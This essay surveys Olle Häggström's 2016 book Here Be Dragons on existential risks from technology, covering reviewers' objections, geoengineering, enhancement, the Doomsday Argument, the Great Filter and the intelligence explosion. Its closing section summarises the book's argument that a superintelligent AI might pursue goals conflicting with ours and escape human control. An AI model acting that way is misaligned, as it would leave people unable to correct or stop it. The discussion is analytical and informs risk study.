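# Olle Häggström's Here Be Dragons (Oxford University Press, 2016): its argument, its reception and its author's later work on AI risk

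## The book, its author and its main claim

*Here Be Dragons: Science, Technology and the Future of Humanity* is a book by Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Oxford University Press published it in January 2016, and a Spanish translation followed the same year. Häggström argues that some scientific and technological advances in prospect could leave humanity worse off or extinct, and that the people who fund and carry out research should steer it with this in mind. He applies the argument to fields including climate engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

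The dragons of the title are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, severe damage to humanity's prospects. A stable worldwide tyranny with no way out could count even if nobody died, but a war that killed billions would not if civilization recovered. This definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Häggström and Rhodes (2019) quoted his 2002 wording in *Guest editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject: an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

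Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve problems across many fields at least as well as a human. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, fell far short of this because it could only play chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields. Bostrom had made the word widely known with *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), which is entirely about AI, whereas Häggström devoted one of his ten chapters to the subject.

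### A probabilist changes course

Häggström trained as an electrical engineer, took a doctorate in mathematical statistics in 1994 and became a full professor in 2000. By April 2012, as Häggström (2012) reported in *Curriculum Vitae*, he had more than 80 peer-reviewed publications, mainly in probability theory, and belonged to three Swedish royal academies. Much of that work, judging by the titles in his *List of publications*, was on percolation, the mathematics of when random local connections join into one huge cluster, as when water finds a way through porous rock. In the CV, he also admitted to an urge, "sometimes irresistible", to tell people when they are wrong, often in public, and wrote that he wanted to make the world a better place but was still unsure how.

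Häggström wrote years later, when introducing his newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, that proving obscure theorems had been fun but in mid-career stopped being enough to motivate him. He "audaciously" decided to work on the most crucial issues facing humanity, and *Here Be Dragons* was an early result of his attempt to identify them. When he wrote it, he had no settled view on which technology would matter most.

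The publication list on Chalmers University of Technology's *Olle Häggström* page shows this change. Alongside percolation papers, it includes a 2010 piece on geoengineering and a 2011 piece on improving human beings. In 2013 Häggström wrote for a Swedish economics journal about the consequences of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. In a 2014 article for general readers, he considered what happens when computers become smarter than people.

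In March 2014 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, of which Häggström was a member, held a meeting called "Emerging technologies and the future of humanity". Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gave a talk there that became Baum (2014), *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies*. Häggström published a short text under the meeting's title in the journal *Physica Scripta* that same year. The meeting's announcement, preserved in The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014), warned against running "blindfolded at full speed" into unknown territory, and the blindfold later became the book's best-known image.

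### What the ten chapters cover

The first chapter, "Science for good and science for bad", sets out the general case. Chapter 2 covers climate change and geoengineering, chapter 3 human enhancement and the idea of copying a mind onto a computer, chapter 4 computers and AI, and chapter 5 nanotechnology. In chapter 6, Häggström discusses what science is and how to reason statistically about things that have never happened. In chapter 7, he argues against the Doomsday Argument, which purports to show by probability alone that humanity will probably end soon. Chapter 8 covers more concrete ways the world could end, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Chapter 9 is about why nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrials, and chapter 10 is about ethics and what people should do. The book has 278 pages and a bibliography that Bergström (2016), in a review for the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk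 tidskrift*, put at more than five hundred works.

The title alludes to the warning that old mapmakers supposedly wrote across unexplored regions, though they hardly ever did. *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile ten-part review on the blog Debunking Denialism, traces the phrase to just two globes, both from around 1500, one of them possibly a cast of the other. The review grants that this has no bearing on whether Häggström's arguments are valid, but takes it as a reason to wonder what else he failed to check.

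### The case for steering research

Häggström gave a compact version of the main argument on the publisher's blog, in *Let us not run blindfolded into the minefield of future technologies*. It has four parts:

1. Most people assume that progress in science and technology is good, and that more of it is better. Universities, funding agencies and government ministries assume so too.
2. The assumption is false. Past advances have improved life enormously and future ones may do the same, but some could do more harm than good, up to and including human extinction.
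3. Halting progress is neither attractive nor realistic.
4. Therefore society should push research in directions likely to do good and away from those likely to end in disaster, and to know which is which it has to study benefits and risks in advance.

Häggström's main example for the book's claim about funding agencies is the Swedish Research Council, where he sat on the scientific council for natural and engineering sciences in 2012. According to the page-numbered account at Debunking Denialism, he describes the Research Council as funding projects for their scientific quality, regardless of what the results might be used for. He calls this a romantic view of knowledge (p. 8) and says on the publisher's blog that he is still drawn to it. But he argues that quality is poorly defined, and that to ignore completely whether research is good or bad for humanity "seems like negligence bordering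 on insanity" (p. 8).

The blogger replies that Häggström has the facts wrong, and that the council used four criteria: scientific quality, novelty and originality, the merits of the applicants, and feasibility. The correction is fair, but it does little to weaken Häggström's complaint that the council ignored the effect of the results on the world, since none of the four criteria concerns this. The blogger adds that the council would surely turn down an evil project, which is probably true, though obviously evil proposals are the easy ones to reject. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who also reviewed the book, offers an anecdote from Britain that fits Häggström's picture better. When British funding agencies began to score research for its impact, their representatives came to Oxford, where someone asked them whether the impact had to be positive and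 they did not respond.

A harder objection is that nobody can tell in advance where research will lead. The blogger points out that space research produced techniques now used in cancer screening, while more than 85 percent of potential treatments, which come from research with a practical aim, fail in early clinical trials. If foresight is that poor, a funding agency that tries to pick beneficial projects may do no better than one that picks good scientists. According to Sandberg, Häggström answers that one can reason about future technology from known facts, using probabilities to handle the uncertainty, and that an uncertain result can still be useful to someone who has to decide. A forecaster in 1900 could probably have said little about the uses of number theory. But the danger is plain in advance when an experiment is meant to find out which changes would let a dangerous influenza virus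 spread between mammals, and Häggström includes recent publications of that kind among his opening examples (p. 4). The unpredictability of science is therefore a much stronger argument against fine-grained steering of basic research than against holding back from a few projects with obvious dangers.

Häggström opens the book with a 2009 science fiction story about such dangers by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (pp. 1–2). Humans meet aliens, compare notes on physics and find that they disagree about one physical constant. The human value is wrong because physicists long ago conspired to falsify it, since anyone who knew the true figure could have made the sun explode with tools that almost everybody owns. The story illustrates how some discoveries might be dangerous and impossible to undo. The blogger objects that the sun has too little mass to become a supernova, but this doesn't affect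 the story's point. The blogger's other objection is relevant: a conspiracy of this sort would never last, because any competent laboratory could measure the constant again.

The blogger then argues against suppressing dangerous findings, which Häggström seems to favour in some cases (p. 246). Secrets leak, as Edward Snowden's disclosures from the US National Security Agency showed. Other governments would suspect a hidden weapons programme and resent a country that kept useful results to itself. A stockpile of secret results would be worth stealing. Secrecy would also keep the results from the scientists who develop vaccines, who are the best defence if an attack comes. Most of these points assume that somebody has done the research and then hidden it, so they do not count against a decision not to do it at all. The exception is the loss to vaccine research, which follows in both cases and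 is the objection that an advocate of steering most needs to answer. Häggström likes to say that "not making a decision is also a decision" (p. 249), to which the blogger replies that a decision can look prudent and still leave everyone less safe.

On the publisher's blog, Häggström gives one sentence to the premise that halting progress is out of the question, and he does not explain why a halt would be unrealistic. He does show the attraction of continuing, citing an estimate, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew from a McKinsey report, that AI and robotics would create $50 trillion of value within ten years. The missing explanation matters because whatever makes it impossible to stop science as a whole, presumably rivalry between states and money, also makes it hard to give up a single lucrative technology. Yet Häggström wants to keep that option. He asks which technologies to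 pursue most eagerly, which to approach with care, and whether to avoid some entirely. In most cases, he says, current understanding is far too limited to tell. One of the few clear cases he names is AI for autonomous weapons, whose effects he expects to be mostly bad.

Häggström describes humanity as running blindfolded into a minefield at full speed. The remedy he proposes is mostly to take off the blindfold. Bergström likewise takes the book's main message to be that the world needs far more research on existential risks.

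Häggström spreads responsibility for the steering widely, over scientists, funding agencies, governments and ordinary citizens. His one institutional proposal, which he says "might be beneficial", is an international body somewhat like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research for governments. The new body would summarize what researchers know about the likely benefits and risks of various technologies and recommend policies. Its job would be harder than the IPCC's, because the IPCC reviews a large and mature literature on one physical system, while Häggström himself says that knowledge about most of these technologies is badly lacking. It could also only advise, so a government that expected to gain from a risky technology could ignore it.

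### What reviewers made of it

The first press reviews were friendly. Häggström (2016) collected them in *Reaktioner på Here Be Dragons*, a post on his Swedish blog, and chose the quotations used here. Jonathon Keats in *New Scientist* called the book "an essential provocation", and *L'Express de Toronto* advised against reading it at night. In the *Financial Times*, Stephen Cave stressed that Häggström is reminding readers that the future is "an uncharted land in which there might be monsters", and does not claim to know how things will turn out. Dominic Lenton, in *Engineering and Technology*, expected some readers to dismiss the book as alarmism, but thought they would be wrong because waiting until more is known leaves the problem to later generations.

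Häggström noted that he had not previously known any of the newspaper and magazine reviewers, but that the bloggers and customer reviewers ranged from good friends to passing acquaintances, which he acknowledged might have influenced their judgement. Devdatt Dubhashi, who had written several papers with him, was amazed at how completely a specialist in the "arcane area of percolation theory" had changed, and welcomed it. David Aldous, another probabilist, gave the book five stars on Amazon and described it as a detailed discussion of a few risks, written like "a kind of erudite blog", that did not claim to be a full survey. The economist Robin Hanson was less enthusiastic in a post also titled *Here Be Dragons*. He found the book mostly abstract and philosophical, and objected to its account of his own forecasts, which Häggström called a partly justified complaint.

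Sandberg thought it an excellent introduction that covers a wide range of topics at the expense of detail, and as much a guide to the tools for thinking about the future as to the dangers. Sandberg was hardly a neutral reviewer, having spoken at the 2014 meeting in Stockholm and worked at an institute whose researchers Häggström often cites. The review ends with a disclosure that the book discusses several of Sandberg's own papers, some of them critically.

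Academic reviews are harder to find than press reviews. The fullest is by the philosopher Bergström, who called the book well written and thought-provoking but spent most of the review disagreeing with Häggström about consciousness, machine intelligence and the value of human survival. Later scholars of existential risk treat the book as part of their field's literature. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves cites it alongside works by Martin Rees, Richard Posner, Bostrom and Toby Ord as a source for the view that new technologies pose very significant existential risks.

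After nine critical instalments, the tenth and last part of Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* is surprisingly favourable. The blogger calls Häggström's work a decent book, as gripping as a thriller, and recommends it even to readers who only want to know how people worried about existential risk argue. The blogger also praises its treatment of climate change, its scepticism about geoengineering and its refutation of the Doomsday Argument, but still speaks of "atrocious nonsense" and finds Häggström far too credulous towards the futurists he admires. The blogger observes that the errors fall mainly in the fields Häggström knows least. He had published research on climate and probability, but not on biology or nanotechnology.

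## What the book says about risks other than AI, and how it weighs them

### How each technology could do harm

Sulphur dioxide sprayed into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet cheaply, because it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the spraying has to continue, while the carbon dioxide that causes the warming stays in the air. If a later generation stops spraying, decades of postponed warming arrive within a few years. According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström doubts that anyone can guarantee the spraying for decades or centuries. War or economic collapse could stop it, and the heat would then hit people already in serious trouble. The sulphur would also not reduce ocean acidity, might damage the ozone layer and could upset regional climates. Sandberg adds that some countries may find the method tempting and could use it without anyone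 else's agreement.

Häggström also mentions proposals to change people instead of the atmosphere. A drug could make them intolerant of meat, or embryo selection could make them smaller, so that they eat less and drive smaller cars (p. 35). He says he is only raising these ideas for debate. Emil Karlsson, the blogger who wrote the hostile review at Debunking Denialism, replies that a treatment that makes the immune system attack cattle proteins might also make it attack similar human proteins.

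Human enhancement, the subject of chapter 3, could do harm through competition. Suppose a drug makes people better at exams and at work. Early users gain an advantage until their rivals start taking it too, but by then anyone who stops falls behind. Everyone pays for the drug and bears its side effects without gaining an advantage over the others. Countries that compete over the abilities of their scientists or soldiers could get stuck in the same arms race, and a ban in one country would only give the others an advantage.

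Karlsson mostly criticizes the chapter's psychology and biology. Häggström remarks that doctors increasingly diagnose ordinary shyness as social anxiety disorder (p. 39), citing only a book review. Karlsson points to a study of American adolescents in which only a fraction of those who called themselves shy had the disorder, and those who had it were considerably more impaired. Karlsson is right that the claim needed better evidence, though the arms-race argument doesn't depend on it.

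Karlsson is less fair about heritability. Häggström writes that genetic factors cause a substantial part of the variation in IQ between individuals (p. 58). Karlsson calls this a gross misunderstanding, because heritability is the share of the variation that genetic differences explain in one population and one environment. "Cause" is too strong, but Häggström avoids the common mistake of treating heritability as the share of one person's intelligence that comes from genes. A more useful objection concerns iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would breed several generations of embryos and pick those with the most promising genes each time. The known genes account for only part of the inherited variation in IQ, and many genes affect several traits at once, so the method could disappoint or have harmful side effects. If so, an arms race over drugs is likely to come sooner than one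 over embryos.

Häggström also writes that he would not feel demeaned to learn that somebody had designed his genes (p. 46). Karlsson imagines a ruler who engineers children whose bodies produce a poison, so that they die without regular doses of an antidote. The example gives good reason to fear some designers, but Häggström said only that design in itself is no more degrading than chance.

Karlsson mentions only one reply, which came before he had published any of this. In a comment under his first instalment, he says Häggström had dismissed the whole series as having run out of air. Karlsson had also sent Häggström studies on social anxiety in 2013, and says Häggström thanked him but more or less ignored the argument.

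Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. A company that could copy its most productive employee thousands of times at little cost would have no reason to hire anyone less able (p. 78). Häggström takes the details from Robin Hanson, who expects the copies to multiply until wages fall to the cost of running one. This is a Malthusian trap, in which population grows until people can only just survive, but the copies would run short of energy and computing time rather than food. Short-lived copies called "spurs" would do most of the work, each existing for a few hours to finish one task. Häggström asks why they would not revolt, and advises readers to take the forecast with a grain of salt "(or a full bushel)".

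Hanson replied that a mind about to create a spur can first ask itself whether it would do the job if it turned out to be the spur. Spurs could also retire to a slower speed instead of ending. He thinks their lives would be worth living, with challenging work and no hunger or disease. But his forecast assumes that copies become much cheaper than human workers, so people who had to live on their wages would be in trouble even if the spurs were content. Bergström objects that one person cannot be in two places at once, so a copy in Gothenburg and a copy in New York cannot be the same person. That counts against uploading as a way to survive death, but it would not stop wages from falling.

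Chapter 5 is about nanotechnology, particularly machines that would build things atom by atom. One danger is a machine that copies itself out of whatever it finds, including living things. If every machine copied itself once an hour, one would become more than 16 million within a day. The other danger is cheap weapons. Some weapons can be controlled today because making them takes rare materials and large plants. A small factory that could make almost anything would remove both obstacles, and it would be dangerous even while doing what its owner wanted. Karlsson thought the chapter was one of the worst in the book. Neither kind of machine existed when Häggström wrote the book, which raises the question of how anyone could put a probability on the danger.

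### Probabilities for things that have never happened

Asteroids have left a record of past impacts, and Häggström puts the risk at one or two in ten thousand per century (p. 188). A new technology has at best a short run of years in which nothing went wrong. He discusses an argument that genetically modified crops must be safe because farmers have grown them for almost twenty years, on more than a billion hectares, without harm from the technique. He writes that this "simply will not do" (pp. 186–187). A rough calculation supports him: if each year counts as an independent trial, twenty harmless years rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual risks above about 14 percent. He wants an explanation of why a catastrophe could not happen, and then cites one, that genetic modification changes a plant less than older breeding methods that everybody accepts. Karlsson accuses him of botching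 the subject and points out that herbicide tolerance gives a plant no advantage in the wild, but this is the kind of explanation Häggström was asking for.

Häggström also recommends allowing for mistakes in experts' calculations, a correction he takes from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg (pp. 187–188). Suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment will create a black hole and swallow the Earth at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that their reasoning contains a mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Karlsson objects that the critics of experts can be wrong too, and so can the critics of the critics. That is true, but a further round of doubt is unlikely to bring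 the figure back down to one in a billion.

Such numbers make little sense to a strict frequentist, for whom a probability is how often something happens in a long series of trials, because humanity can go extinct only once. A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, and so can apply it to a single event. The Bayesian method starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, set before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each prior by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. But when evidence is scarce, the answer depends heavily on the priors.

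Häggström distinguishes two ways of being a Bayesian (p. 165). A fully rational Bayesian has a consistent set of probabilities for everything and revises them all whenever a new fact arrives. Bergström agrees that no real decision-maker can be expected to do this. A practical Bayesian applies the same mathematics to one problem at a time and treats the prior as an assumption like any other. Bergström is less convinced by Häggström's claim that decision-makers need probabilities at all (pp. 161–163), since decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without them. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule helps little here, because almost every option, including doing nothing, could end in extinction.

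### The Doomsday Argument

Chapter 7 deals with an argument that claims to predict the end of humanity from a single number. Give every human a number in order of birth, from 1 up to N, the total who will ever live. A human picked at random has a 95 percent chance of falling outside the first 5 percent. There have been about 100 billion births so far, so a person alive today has a number of about 100 billion. If that number is outside the first 5 percent, then N is less than 20 times 100 billion, or 2 trillion. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that limit in less than 15,000 years. (Karlsson's account of the book has a limit nearer 1 trillion, which is what a lower count of past births would give.)

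Häggström's main objection is that nobody picked the person at random (p. 174). The 95 percent applies to a random draw from all humans, past and future. Once the number is fixed at 100 billion, nothing random is left in the calculation, and N is simply unknown. Saying that N is below 2 trillion with 95 percent probability confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

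A frequentist version presents the argument as a significance test, which rejects large values of N because they make such an early birth number improbable. Such a test should reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, but that guarantee also depends on the birth number being drawn at random. If humanity has a vast future, everyone who runs the test today will get the wrong answer.

The Bayesian version is harder to dismiss. Suppose N is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of having a particular birth number is 1/N, which is a thousand times greater for the smaller figure, so learning one's birth number raises the probability of the short future from 50 to 99.9 percent. Häggström replies that nobody has a good prior for N, that the calculation ignores all other evidence about humanity's prospects, and that there is no agreement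 on which of two ways to update is right (pp. 176–181). The result also depends on who counts as human (p. 181).

The second way of updating brings the odds back to even. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argued that people should reason as if they might never have existed. A future with a thousand times as many people then offers a thousand times as many chances to exist, which exactly cancels the factor of a thousand. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, responded with a version of the doomsday argument meant to withstand this objection, in which a preference for universes with more observers has no effect on the number expected here. It still treats people alive now as a typical sample, an assumption Häggström disputes.

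One of his objections is weaker. He complains that the argument would rule out an infinite N without any empirical evidence, and calls this "a pretty good shot at a reductio ad absurdum" (p. 181). Karlsson, who otherwise praises the chapter, answers that a method can fail for infinite numbers and still work for finite ones.

### The Great Filter

In chapter 9, Häggström looks for evidence about humanity's future in the sky. The universe contains an enormous number of planets that might support life, and yet astronomers have seen no sign of anybody. Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that a planet gives rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space is the Great Filter. On his blog, Häggström sets out the idea with three quantities:

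- N is the number of potentially life-supporting planets in the observable universe, perhaps 10²².
- p is the probability that such a planet produces a civilization like ours.
- q is the probability that a civilization like ours goes on to become visible across the universe.

The expected number of visible civilizations is Npq. If it were large, there would almost certainly be at least one, and astronomers would have noticed it. So Npq is not large, and since N is huge, p or q or both must be tiny. If p is one in a million, there should be 10¹⁶ civilizations like ours, and q can hardly be more than about 10⁻¹⁶. If p is 10⁻²², there should be about one, and q could be anything. This is why Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars lifeless. Life there would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a larger p, and therefore a smaller q, more plausible.

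Some of Karlsson's objections to this are mistaken. He says that it is invalid to multiply N by p, because the conditions that make a planet fit for life also affect its chance of producing a civilization. But p is defined as the chance for a planet already counted as potentially life-supporting, so multiplying is correct. He also says that light from distant civilizations may not have reached Earth yet. Häggström estimates that this changes the result by about a factor of ten (p. 209), which matters little beside 10²². Karlsson has a better point about p. Häggström looks for improbable steps in the history of life on Earth, such as the first self-copying molecule, but another planet might reach the same level by a different route. So p could be larger than Earth's history suggests, which would make the conclusion gloomier.

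Häggström tested Bostrom's reasoning with Vilhelm Verendel, a colleague at Chalmers. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, a paper that appeared in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in 2017, use the same N, p and q. They write the Great Filter as the claim that Npq is not much greater than 1, and call it a plausible conjecture, not a known truth. They split p into r, the chance that a planet develops simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilization like ours. The probability of silence from N planets is then (1 − rsq)ᴺ. They calculated how the expected value of q changes if somebody finds simple life on one other planet, and tried three priors:

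1. **Uniform.** All values of r, s and q between 0 and 1 are equally likely, independently of each other. Finding life lowers the expected q sharply.
2. **Log-uniform.** Each power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is equally likely, again independently. Finding life still lowers the expected q.
3. **Log-uniform and identical.** The three probabilities are equal, so a universe is either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile at every stage. Finding life raises the expected q.

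Verendel and Häggström distrust the uniform prior because it almost rules out the possibility that life arises only through an extremely unlikely accident. They also find the third prior too extreme, but show that the good-news result still holds if a little of the uniform prior is mixed in. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs an assumption about how the stages are related, which one example of life elsewhere would not provide. They still think the argument has some appeal, and describe any conclusion as "highly tentative".

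They deliberately left out the fact that humans exist. Observers will find that they have evolved whether p is large or small, so their existence may not be evidence about p. In June 2016 the astrophysicist Adam Frank wrote in *The New York Times* that it bordered on the irrational to doubt that there had been other advanced civilizations. Häggström answered on his blog that nobody knows whether p is 0.9 or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, once scientific uncertainty is properly included, it was never unlikely that humans would be alone in the observable universe, so the absence of signs of other civilizations is no reason for pessimism about human survival. Discovering life on Mars could still be a bad sign for human survival.

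A small q need not mean extinction. Häggström considers the Bullerby scenario, named after Astrid Lindgren's stories of Swedish country life, in which humanity adopts green energy and sustainable farming and never travels to other stars (p. 212). He thinks it implausible, except perhaps under a totalitarian world government, because life tends to expand and modern economies and science depend on growth. Karlsson replies that a stable society can still change, since growth and decline can balance. But one expanding civilization is enough to fill a galaxy (p. 210), so the scenario would explain the lack of evidence of other civilizations only if nearly all of them stayed home permanently.

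It is also unclear what anyone should do on learning that q is tiny. In a 2013 blog post, Häggström said he had hoped that the knowledge would help humanity beat the odds. He then quoted a reply by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that if nearly every civilization at our stage fails, then whatever they tried did not work. The fact that humans have chosen a plan is therefore itself evidence that it will fail. In Shulman's view, only a plan that hardly any other civilization would think of could avoid this problem, and awareness of the Great Filter is probably common. Häggström ended the post by asking readers whether Shulman was wrong.

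### Messages to aliens

Häggström thinks it "inexcusably reckless" to send messages to any extraterrestrial civilizations that may exist (p. 223). A more advanced civilization might destroy humanity for raw materials, or to prevent it from becoming a threat (p. 221). Bergström reports that Häggström would perhaps stop radar astronomy as well (p. 225). Karlsson calls this a ban on radio astronomy, but radar astronomy is the more likely target, because it sends out strong pulses while most radio astronomy only receives signals.

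The usual objection to the case against messaging aliens is that Earth has been leaking radio and television signals for decades. Häggström answers that if a message makes no difference to whether aliens notice us, there is no point in sending it (p. 224). Karlsson replies that senders can choose a message's direction and content, which could bring benefits at almost no extra risk. His argument holds for aliens who already know about humanity and would learn more from a message than from old television. But for any others, a message is useful only if it attracts their attention, which is the danger. Karlsson also notes that aliens could detect Earth from the slight dimming of the sun as the planet passes in front of it, but this would show them only a planet, not a civilization.

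Neither side knows how likely hostile aliens are, but a few enthusiasts with a transmitter can send messages without waiting to find out. Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017), a post on the later debate, endorses the writer Steven Johnson's suggestion that society define a special class of decisions that might create a risk of extinction. The class would include decisions about superintelligent computers as well as messages to extraterrestrials.

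### How much the future counts

Whether such precautions are worth taking depends on how much weight we give future people. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 3 percent, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than a two-millionth of the same benefit today, so preventing a catastrophe then would justify hardly any sacrifice now. Häggström opposes discounting people's welfare in this way (pp. 230–235), but concedes that without any discounting the present generation might have to live at the bare minimum for the sake of its descendants (p. 235). Bergström says that he wavers, and compares the problem to how much the rich should give to the poor.

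Häggström also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone (p. 237). Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent could have an immense number of descendants who would otherwise never exist. Most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

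This reasoning is hard to limit. Karlsson attributes to Häggström and Bostrom an estimate of up to 10⁵⁴ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁴ lives, about a thousand times as many people as have ever lived. By that measure, almost any precaution is worthwhile, however far-fetched the danger. Häggström tries to distance himself from such arguments (pp. 240–244). Bergström reads him as drawn to the conclusion that humanity should spend nearly everything it has on survival, but unwilling to accept it because of the burden on people alive now (p. 241).

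Bergström's most basic complaint is that Häggström gives no argument in the book that survival is good. Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths (p. 228), and he accepts Hume's law, that what ought to be never follows from facts alone (p. 226). So he cannot appeal to the fact that most people want humanity to survive. Bergström suggests drily that perhaps there should be a vote. He thinks whether survival is good depends on how future people would live. If war, disease and poverty awaited them, it might be better if they never existed. He adds that if much happier conscious robots replaced humans, that might be no more of a catastrophe than the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

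The missing argument only slightly weakens the case for studying the risks, because nearly everyone who might fund the research already wants humanity to survive. It is a bigger problem for Parfit's comparison, which assumes that people who may never be born count for almost as much as the living and that most of their lives would be good. Someone can want humanity to survive without accepting either assumption.

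## The book's argument that superintelligent AI could escape human control

Häggström starts the AI chapter with the mathematics behind computers (pp. 86–95), then turns to unemployment (pp. 98–101), where he worries that machines could take over many kinds of work faster than people can retrain. The rest is mainly about superintelligence. He argues that AGI is possible, may arrive this century and could set off an intelligence explosion. He also argues that the resulting superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours, and that people might then be unable to stop it.

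Most of the reviewers' objections come from Bergström, who doubts that a program can be creative, and Karlsson, who objects to nearly everything. In a comment under his post on Debunking Denialism, Karlsson wrote that he expected the post to be by far the weakest part of his series because he did not know the field well. He also conceded that he had not refuted the worry about unemployment, which he had treated as a fallacy in the post.

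### AGI within the century

Häggström defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" (p. 104), meaning the ability to find good ways of reaching goals in many fields without wasting time or resources. Only performance counts, so a machine could be intelligent without feeling anything. He rejects the better-known Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. One reason is that programs with canned replies have sometimes fooled gullible judges (p. 103).

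Häggström calls it "anthropo-hubristic and insane" to believe that human intelligence is the highest possible (p. 101). Karlsson agrees, but points out that this doesn't show that computers can surpass us. Häggström's more specific suggestion, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that programmers could breed programs as farmers breed crops, keeping the cleverest in each generation (p. 107). Karlsson replies that farmers select for one or a few visible traits, in plants that tolerate many unrelated genetic changes, whereas similar changes might ruin an efficient program. That is a fair reason to doubt this method, but AGI would still be possible if any other method worked.

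Häggström also cites surveys of experts on whether and when human-level AI will arrive (pp. 106–107). Karlsson's case is stronger here. AI researchers had been predicting human-level AI for about sixty years and had always been wrong, and he compares them to Christians who keep announcing the Second Coming. This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but it is weaker evidence that AGI is impossible, because AI kept improving in the meantime, if only at narrow tasks. Häggström counts this improvement as progress (p. 106).

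Häggström quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who defines intelligence as the ability to use "novel means" to reach a goal (p. 116). Bergström asks how a program could find novel means when it can learn only within its original instructions. Deep Blue could choose a move that nobody had ever played, but he asks whether it could have thought of poisoning Kasparov's coffee.

Ada Lovelace, who worked on designs for a computing machine, raised this doubt in the nineteenth century. She held that the programmer deserves the credit for anything creative the machine does. In *Are large language models intelligent?*, Häggström (2023) retells Alan Turing's 1950 reply that, by the same reasoning, no human is creative either, since genes, upbringing and education shape everything a person writes. Turing proposed calling someone creative if they produce something that nobody else had anticipated.

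Turing pointed out that some machines were already creative by that standard in 1950, and in 2023 Häggström saw new examples every day from language models and other AI systems. Bergström could still say that people choose the goals and machines find only the means, but Pinker's definition requires no more than finding the means.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Häggström uses a toy model by Yudkowsky to explain why this might happen quickly (p. 108). The model builds on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half or two. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed takes a fixed amount of research. As long as humans do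 the research, the doublings come at regular intervals. But if the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve, each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time.

If the first doubling takes 18 months, the figure in Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the next ones take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on. All the doublings together take 36 months, after which the machines are, on paper, infinitely fast.

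This depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes r times as much work as the one before, then each interval is r/2 times the previous one, because the researchers are also twice as fast. For r below 2, the intervals add up to 36/(2 − r) months, which is 72 months for r = 1.5. At r = 2 every doubling takes the same time, and above 2 each takes longer than the last.

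| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (r) | First four intervals, in months | Time until machines are about 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 15 years |
| 2.5 | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | 50 years |

Yudkowsky expects only that research would go substantially faster if the researchers could speed themselves up, not that real machines would follow such a curve exactly. He also uses the chipmaker Intel to suggest a range for r. Intel put exponentially more research hours and money into successive generations of chips, so r was more than 1. But computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which would put r below 2, in the range where growth is explosive.

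Some of the work doesn't speed up when the researchers do. Robin Hanson asked why the word processor didn't set off an intelligence explosion, since better writing tools help people do research, including research on writing tools. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), Häggström suggested that writing may be 2 percent of research, while an AI's thinking may be 90 percent. If the other 10 percent cannot speed up, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster, and the intervals in the toy model stop shrinking at 1.8 months. Progress would still be very fast, but it would stop accelerating. Häggström thought the AI might find ways to speed up the remaining 10 percent too, but he was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered Hanson.

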